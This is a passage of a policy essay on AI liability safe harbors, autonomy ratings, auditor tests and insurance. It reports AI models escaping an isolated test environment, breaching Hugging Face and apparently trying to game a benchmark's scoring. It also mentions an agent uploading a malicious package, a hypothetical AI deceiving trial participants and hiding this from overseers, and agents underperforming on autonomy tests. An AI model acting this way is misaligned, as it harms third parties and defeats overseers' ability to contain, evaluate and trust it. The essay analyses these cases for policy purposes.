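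Texas and Utah have AI laws with defenses of this kind. The Texas law bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing or feedback, or through internal review if it follows a recognized risk framework. This resembles the EPA's Audit Policy, except that the defense itself doesn't require the company to report or fix the violation. A company also has a defense when someone else uses its system in a banned way.

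Utah's law covers chatbots that offer something like therapy. A supplier has a defense to certain claims under the state's professional licensing rules if it files a written policy with the state and follows it. The policy must describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists, tests the chatbot and responds when a user is in danger.

| Measure | Status | Liability removed or reduced | Main condition | Who checks |
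|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Bill, in committee in April 2026 | All liability for critical harms, unless intentional or reckless | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol until release | A court, after the harm |
| RISE Act (federal) | Bill, introduced in 2025 | Civil liability for errors when a professional uses the product for a client | Publish technical documents and disclose known limits | A court, after the harm |
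| SB 813 (California) | Bill, did not pass in 2025 | Claims for injury and property damage | Obtain certification | A private body that the state authorizes |
| Ball's plan | Proposal from 2025 | Tort liability for users' misuse | Meet a heightened standard of care | One of several private bodies that the government authorizes |
| Texas AI law | In force since January 2026 | State penalties under the same law | Find the violation through testing, feedback or internal review | The attorney general and the courts |
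| Utah chatbot law | In force since May 2025 | Certain professional licensing claims | File a written policy and follow it | A court, although the state receives the policy in advance |

### None of them limits the design

SB 3444 and the RISE Act mainly require publication. Utah goes further by requiring a supplier to follow its policy after the chatbot is in use. Texas rewards companies that look for their own violations, and following a recognized standard can help them qualify. SB 813 and Ball's plan depend on outside review.

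None of the six requires a developer to limit a system's autonomy or generality. The RISE Act comes closest, since its liability protection applies only when a professional uses the product. But the product could still be highly autonomous, and the developer could sell the same model to everyone else. Utah's law applies only to mental health chatbots, but it doesn't limit how general the underlying model can be.

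A private certifier could require controllable designs. Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and research on ways to control models. But the plan lets certifiers set the standards, and a developer could choose a certifier that cared more about cybersecurity than about whether people can stop an agent.

Liability shields without design conditions may favor riskier systems. In the worked example at the start, the autonomous product was worth $91 million to the firm under fault-based liability, and the limited one was worth $79.1 million. If publishing a document eliminated liability for both, their values would rise to $100 million and $80 million, before subtracting the small cost of the document. The autonomous product's lead would grow from about $12 million to $20 million because it carried more liability than the limited one.

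A few proposals address control through rules that impose liability rather than rules that remove it. For example, the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would never let a developer defend itself by claiming that the model "acted on its own", according to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Under the institute's strict liability bill, developers that give up control of a model by releasing its weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that the model or its derivatives cause (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

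### Ball's case for limiting liability

Ball argues in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the American software industry grew quickly partly because developers were hard to sue. Most disclaim liability in their contracts, and lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in programming. But courts have begun to make exceptions. For instance, Snap faced a product liability claim over a feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving.

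Ball thinks judges could extend such rulings to AI without legislation, as they did when they developed strict product liability in the twentieth century. The AI industry would then face large and unpredictable verdicts. He compares the current system to a casino, where a few lucky plaintiffs win a great deal. He therefore considers defending the status quo riskier for developers than accepting a compromise.

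He suggests two compromises. In one, developers would accept a central regulator in return for a safe harbor or a firm limit on liability. In the other, they would earn protection by following best practices. Because those practices would be voluntary, a startup with a better idea could ignore them and rely on insurance.

Ball also outlines a more unusual system in which AI programs negotiate contracts between developers and business customers. A developer might offer to cover most of a florist's losses but a much smaller share of a hospital's. The system would shield participating developers from tort claims, and customers would know in advance what compensation to expect.

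A commenter on Hyperdimensional objected that contracts don't solve the hardest problem, which is harm to people who never signed one. If an agent damages a stranger's property because its developer was careless, someone has to bear the loss, and the developer could have prevented the accident much more easily than the stranger. The commenter added that high legal costs hurt victims as well as companies, and that lawmakers could reduce those costs without abolishing the claims.

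Ball suggested that the contracts could include compensation for third parties. That could work if a law set minimum amounts, since the developer and its customer would otherwise have little reason to offer third parties much.

His private certification plan protects bystanders more, because it removes liability only for misuse by users. If an agent caused harm on its own, the victim could apparently still sue the developer. But a terrorist or an anonymous hacker who misuses a model usually can't pay, so their victims may have nobody else to sue.

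Competition among certifiers creates another problem, because developers may prefer the most lenient one. Ball anticipates this and would have the government authorize and oversee the certifiers, but he also hopes to avoid the delays and political pressure that come with a central regulator. Overseeing certifiers closely enough to keep them strict would bring back some of that delay and pressure.

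Ball accepts some AI liability. His draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would "clarify and reinforce the common law", the judge-made rules that include negligence, as a way to govern AI. He acknowledges that the contract system is poorly suited to catastrophes, and thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them.

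### Weil's case for stronger liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Munis that SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible". He agrees with Ball that ordinary damages don't deter catastrophes well, because no company could pay for the harm. But he would fix this by making developers pay more for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. The system deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

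The expected cost of that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

and Weil would have the developer pay it as punitive damages, which comes to $20 million for each participant. The company can never pay for the trillion-dollar catastrophe, but it may be able to pay for having risked it. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance. A developer that could neither convince an insurer that its system was safe nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself would be unable to deploy the system.

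Weil prefers strict liability for the rest of the harm. Negligence rewards a developer only for adopting known precautions, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. Under strict liability, a developer that invented a better way to control its agents would save money whenever the method prevented an accident. Courts also wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a very technical field.

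The near-miss awards would face serious legal obstacles. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the victim's losses. Weil's example uses a multiple of 200, while Tesla and three state attorneys general argue in the Benavides case that the multiple should be no more than three. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

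The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. At 0.02%, the developer would owe $200 million, and at 2% it would owe $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate risks before they can decide how strict to be. A jury at least knows how the system failed. The comparison is fair, but a regulator can revise a rule after a year, while a mistaken $20 billion verdict could bankrupt a company.

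Weil admits his plan works badly if small accidents don't come before large ones. A system might behave well until it is capable enough to cause a disaster, or developers might learn to prevent minor accidents without reducing the risk of major ones. He also thinks direct regulation of open-weight models may be necessary, because no court would hold a company responsible for what its competitors build, even if its release helped them and led them to rush.

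Weil also favors subsidies as the answer to Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability ignores AI's wider benefits. Both may be right about different systems, since society loses a lot when useful code is withheld from honest programmers but very little when an agent is prevented from deceiving its supervisors.

### What developers could owe in late 2026

The value of a safe harbor depends on how much liability developers would face without it, which is still unclear in American law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that a developer was careless, while standards for careful AI development are still emerging.

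Proving fault might be easier than it sounds. Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer that someone was at fault without examining the software. That inference works when it is obvious what the system should have done, but it would help less with an agent that made thousands of decisions before anything went wrong.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue existing liability laws would work better. But Eastland also reports that few precedents establish who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be.

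Weil is more pessimistic about agents that act on their own. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person intended the attack. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that the law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make companies answerable. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also sees gaps in the law, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

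Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill these gaps:

| Proposal | Stage | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from 2025 | AI systems are products, so victims can sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Developers and deployers must take care to prevent foreseeable harm |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | No text published as of mid-September 2026 | Developers must design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government may block unsafe models |
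| Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI agents | Proposed by October 2026 | Developers are liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking ability |
| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft, October 2026 | Developers are liable for harm even if they took reasonable care |

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Under the bill, businesses that deploy AI systems could also be liable if they modified or misused them. A deployer could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This rule would steer many lawsuits toward the developer, which is best able to change the model.

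The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would override some state AI rules while letting states adopt stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The bill under negotiation in the Senate would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A developer therefore can't be sure that a state safe harbor will last. SB 3444 would end by its own terms if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

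Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is closest to the strict liability in Aguirre's scheme. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). News accounts of the draft mention no shield for developers that keep their agents easy to control. If Congress passed a rule like this, a design-based safe harbor would be worth a great deal to developers, because without one even careful developers would have to pay for accidents.

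Other policymakers want to reduce liability. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Ball's plan would give developers similar protection only if they passed an outside review. If they could get that protection without a review, they would have much less reason to volunteer for one.

### Europe's new product rules

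The European Union has gone further than the United States in settling the question. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

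The directive has large gaps for AI agents. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and it doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for work. If an agent destroyed a company's servers, the company would have to rely on another law. The directive applies only to products that companies have put on the market or into service, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that escaped during a developer's internal tests.

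The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped with some of these cases by making it easier for victims to get evidence and prove that a careless company had caused their losses. Jahangir reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, thinks the AI Act is sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, although several members of the European Parliament disagree.

The Product Liability Directive also makes a developer's liability depend partly on control. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update within its control. A developer that can still update its model may therefore be liable for more defects that appear later than one that can't. This is a weaker version of the incentive that led file-sharing companies to give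 up control of their networks.

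## Whether limits on autonomy and generality can be checked and would be worth accepting

A legislature that wanted to reward limited AI systems, as Aguirre proposes, would need a way to measure autonomy and generality. Researchers have published several scales, but mostly to describe AI agents rather than to decide who pays for an accident. Developers would also have to believe the limits were worth accepting, which would depend partly on how much they could earn from less restricted agents.

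### Grading autonomy

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers grade autonomy by how well an agent performs tasks, by the agent's role, or by the role left to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the user's role. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

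| Level | Feng and colleagues: what the user does | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | Acts only as a person dictates |
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Automates one task |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work and can take over at any time | Automates a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take control |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Does most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions |
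| 4 | Approver: steps in when the agent is stuck or needs permission | Does all tasks in certain circumstances |
| 5 | Observer: can only watch, or press an emergency off switch | Does all tasks without oversight |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a simple program that runs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy. This separation would suit a safe harbor because a developer could qualify without making its model less capable. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is for rating the risks of agents that organizations build internally, has already adopted their autonomy scale.

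Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to test an agent's level. An evaluator has the agent attempt a set of tasks without a user's help. If the agent reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5. If it fails, a user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then more in each round, until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This test can give an agent a lower autonomy level just for being less competent. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and two agents have identical permissions and are equally free to act. One completes 85% of the tasks alone and gets level 5. The other completes 60% alone and passes only with a user's advice, so it gets level 3. This flaw would matter for liability, because a developer could get a lower rating by making its agent underperform during the test. An auditor deciding whether to grant a liability shield should test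 whether the agent can act without the user, regardless of how well it does so.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) assesses autonomy by inspecting the software around the model, without running the agent. It scores which actions the software allows, where the agent can operate, how its steps fit together, when it consults a person, and what it records. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and put seven in the category for agents that never consult the user.

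The researchers' scores agreed fairly well overall, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was similar on human involvement (0.65) but poor on which actions an agent could take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools. This is a serious weakness because an agent's possible actions largely determine how much damage it can do.

Code can also mislead an inspector. AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent ask for human input after every step, but the agent may continue after a delay if its developer has set up an automatic reply. In other designs, a person talks to one agent while several others work out of sight.

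### Counting tasks

Generality is harder to measure than autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale runs from a system that can master one task, such as a single game, to one that can do everything human minds can. They give both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3 out of 5, for handling several different kinds of task. A scale this coarse could separate a Go program from a chatbot but would not capture much of the progress among general models.

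The European Union's AI Act sets criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) reports that these include how many tasks a model can do without more training and how well it can learn new ones. But for most of the criteria, it isn't clear what result would be enough to classify a model as a systemic risk. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although training compute is a weak indicator of the range of tasks a model can do.

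A regulator could instead write a long list of tasks and count how many a system performs above a set score. For a product that claims to be narrow, the auditor would mostly check that it refuses requests outside its scope. If the auditor tries *n* randomly chosen requests of this kind and the product refuses them all, the true failure rate for such requests is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or 0.1% for 3,000 requests. The result wouldn't hold for someone who keeps rewording a request until the product complies.

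### One model in three products

Suppose a company offers the same general model as a chatbot without tools, as a coding agent, and inside a hospital product that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. The table gives rough ratings based on the published definitions.

| Product | Autonomy (Feng and colleagues) | Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Generality of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
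| Chatbot | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Coding agent, user approves each command | 2 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Coding agent, running unattended | 4 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Drug warning tool | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All the systems in the table use the same model, which has a generality of 3 or 4. The drug warning tool is clearly narrow if the legal test applies to the product, but no system in the table is narrow if the test applies to the model. Aguirre's condition for narrow systems is closer to a test of the model, because it requires the developer to have trained the system specifically for its tasks. The drug warning tool would therefore probably fail it, although it might still qualify as passive.

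The coding agent's rating depends on a setting that the user controls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as something that the model, the user and the product shape together in a deployment, rather than as a fixed property of a model.

A limit on a product may also disappear when someone else uses the same model. Customers can connect a chat model to tools. If the developer has released the model's weights, other people can retrain it to remove a restriction. People can also combine several limited systems into a less limited one.

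The model's developer may not know that any of this has happened. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests from a customer's software belong to the same agent session, and it cannot see whether a person reviews the results later. A developer in this position could certify its own coding product but could not honestly certify that every product built on its model is passive.

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that fit this situation. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates, given a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but argues only that the agent stays at or below a stated level. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or changing the environment, though minor updates could get a faster review.

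A law could shield the model's developer from liability only for harm from certified products. The developer would then have a reason to prefer customers who keep the limits in place. But it could still be liable for harm when it sold unrestricted access to the model, which may be a large part of its business.

### Limits that an auditor can test

An auditor doesn't need a perfect scale to check particular limits.

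| Limit | How to test it | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Try forbidden actions from inside the system | A route that the auditor didn't think of |
| Approval steps | Confirm that nothing happens until a person responds, and plant harmful actions among the requests | Users who later turn approval off or stop reading |
| Task scope | Send requests from outside the permitted range | Persistent users who find an exception |
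| Logs | Compare the log with what the agent did on a test computer | Whether anyone reads the log |
| Shutdown | Stop the agent in the middle of a task and time it | Copies running elsewhere |

These tests work best for limits that ordinary software enforces. A limit that comes only from the model's training is harder to verify. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when it is unsure. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An auditor can measure that tendency, but the tendency doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask before it does something dangerous.

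A requirement that users approve a system's actions is easy to test, but users may later turn it off. Claude Code requires users to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. A certificate based on the assumption that approval is always on would be wrong for a large share of experienced users' sessions.

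Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It points out that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that experienced users are still watching. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but the earlier examples of radiologists and Tesla drivers also show that a human check can fail.

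The interruptions are weaker evidence of supervision than they seem, because none of the common reasons on Anthropic's list was specifically about preventing harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

A better condition might require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. People could review 8,000 actions far more carefully than the whole sample, but someone would still have to decide in advance which actions count as hard to undo.

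### When harm comes before release

A developer can cause harm before it has a product to certify. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got onto the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to City & State PA (2026).

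The Decoder reports OpenAI's early account that its agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. METR also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. In its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company says it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

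A safe-harbor condition that applied only at release would have done nothing about these incidents. Kierans and colleagues argue more generally that AI's risks emerge during development. They cite research suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with broader permissions than customers get and little visibility to regulators. The condition should therefore apply whenever a system can act, including during tests and internal work.

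OpenAI's isolated environment was a limit on permissions, and it failed to contain models that were good at hacking. Containment needs its own tests, preferably with an attacker at least as capable as the model. Anthropic's mistake was more basic, and an auditor could probably have found it by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment.

Strict liability for accidents during tests could discourage developers from testing how well their models hack, since they can't find out without letting the models try. Developers might then release models they understand less well. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by shielding tests that meet strict containment conditions. These might require an independent engineer to confirm that the network is closed, and a person or program outside the test to watch the agents and be able to stop them.

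Such conditions would also have to cover credentials, because an agent with a working password can get into a system without bypassing any security controls. In August, state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI for records of cases in which its models had found exposed credentials and used them on other public services.

### What a developer would give up

Businesses and programmers want agents. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity from coding agents more than doubled after late 2025, and that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Some of that revenue comes from chatbots and other products that could qualify as passive.

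As a rough illustration, suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual sales and would lose 20% of them, or $10 billion, by making its systems passive. If 30% of the lost sales would have been profit, the limits would cost it $3 billion a year. It would accept them only if they reduced its expected liability by more than that each year. Both percentages are invented.

| Kind of harm avoided | How often it would have to happen otherwise |
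|---|---|
| Accidents that cost the developer $1 million each | 3,000 times a year |
| A disaster that costs it $20 billion | A 15% chance each year |
| A disaster that costs it $200 billion | A 1.5% chance each year |

The real cost of the limits may be higher, because investors value AI developers largely for their expected growth. Trout calculated in 2025 that investors valued Anthropic at about 30 times its last annual revenue. Such a company might protect its sales even if that reduced its expected profit after liability.

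However, a developer could keep selling autonomous agents with enforced limits if the law's condition for controllable systems were easier to meet than Aguirre's guarantee of safety. If logs, restricted permissions and a reliable shutdown cost the developer 2% of its sales instead of 20%, the reduction in liability needed to make these limits worth accepting would fall from $3 billion to $300 million.

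### When insurers reduce risk

Insurers could turn the uncertain threat of lawsuits into an annual premium for developers. According to Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, this reduces harm only if insurers' inspections, pricing and refusals of coverage outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

According to Trout, insurers tend to make more effort when they have a few large policyholders and could lose a great deal in one accident. Specialized insurers do better than general ones, and so do mutuals, which the policyholders own. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on the results.

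If liability depends on vague questions of fault, an insurer may find it cheaper to help its customers look careful than to make them safer. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damaging information after breaches. Clear and strict liability gives insurers less opportunity to do this, which is an argument for Aguirre's rule. But insurers have less to lose from accidents involving shielded products, so they have less reason to inspect those products.

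Trout doubts that an effective insurance market for AI catastrophes will appear by itself. He recommends requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a single specialized mutual. He would not let them meet the requirement just by buying coverage from an insurer they own.

### What insurance covers and what developers could pay

When Trout wrote in December 2025, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. But he considered it nearly certain that those policies excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what an insurer pays for a single claim. If an AI agent caused a long blackout, most victims' losses would probably be uninsured.

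The largest policies for airlines and nuclear operators seem to be in the low billions of dollars. Trout estimated that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of coverage in total. He thought Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion judgment themselves, but that many startups would go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

His figures for Anthropic, which he valued at about $60 billion, are now far out of date. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the company had raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. Anthropic could therefore very probably pay $20 billion, which makes the threat of strict liability more credible than it was a year earlier.

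Even the richest developer would be judgment-proof against a large enough catastrophe. A company's market value overstates what it could pay, because that value is not cash and its shares would fall sharply after a disaster its product caused. The $1 trillion in damage in Weil's example is about 50 times the insurance coverage that Trout thinks a company could buy.

### The case that legal risk would steer developers

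Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) most directly states the prediction behind a design-based shield. It proposes five levels of autonomy, with more liability shifting from users to developers as an agent becomes more autonomous. If the law held the most autonomous agents to a higher standard, developers might favor agents one or two levels down, with control points where, for example, a user must approve financial transactions.

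Corporate customers could add to this pressure. Eastland reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are using AI agents in more of their operations. Because the law on who is liable is unsettled, a bank's lawyers might prefer a certified agent. Trout notes that AI developers practically need general liability and cyber insurance to do business with large companies. A developer could therefore lose many of its best customers if an insurer refused to cover an agent without a shutdown control.

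Investors have a similar interest. They can factor a chance of losing $20 billion into the share price, so a developer that wants to sell more shares has reason to reduce that risk.

Interface's scheme could go wrong as Tesla's supervised label did, with the developer blaming a user who approved actions without understanding them. Interface also recognizes that users may deploy a very autonomous agent carelessly if they expect the developer to pay. It proposes that both sides keep some liability.

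### The case that it would not

Competition is the strongest reason for doubt. Trout argues that AI companies' leaders believe they are in a race with enormous stakes, and that this belief distorts their decisions more than their inability to pay does. He suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but a leader who thinks the winner will shape humanity's future is unlikely to slow down for a lower insurance premium.

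Some competitors would also be beyond the law's reach. A foreign company with no American assets could ignore an American judgment, and nobody can recall open weights after people have downloaded them. If a liability rule made domestic agents much less useful, some customers would switch to these alternatives, and victims might find it harder to collect damages. The law could partly prevent this by holding businesses liable when they deploy foreign or open-weight agents, since many of these businesses have assets in the United States.

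Uninsurable catastrophes weaken the incentive further, and an insurance requirement can't fix this if no insurer will sell enough coverage. In a related case, American law limits nuclear operators' liability to the insurance available. Kierans and colleagues say this limit helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't reduce the damage an accident could cause.

### Signs that legal risk has changed AI products

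The clearest example of a developer limiting its product without the promise of a safe harbor involves companion chatbots rather than agents. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a central feature of the product. Several families had already sued the company, and a court had let one of the cases proceed. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because the company also faced critical news coverage and questions from regulators.

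Trout reports that more insurers are adding AI exclusions to their policies as losses grow. These exclusions leave developers with more of the risk, which would make a liability shield more valuable, but they also mean fewer insurers have a reason to inspect AI systems.

There is less evidence for agents. According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of states told OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in that its failure to ensure its products' safety posed an imminent risk of substantial harm. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed the company on August 24, and the Los Angeles Times reported that California sued it in November. These actions are too recent to show whether they will change how OpenAI builds or tests its agents.

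Claude Code's approval step shows how hard it will be to tell why a developer includes a control. A developer might require approval by default because it fears lawsuits or because new users don't yet trust the agent with their files. If developers already include such controls for commercial reasons, a safe harbor that required nothing more would have the same weakness as the harassment defense.
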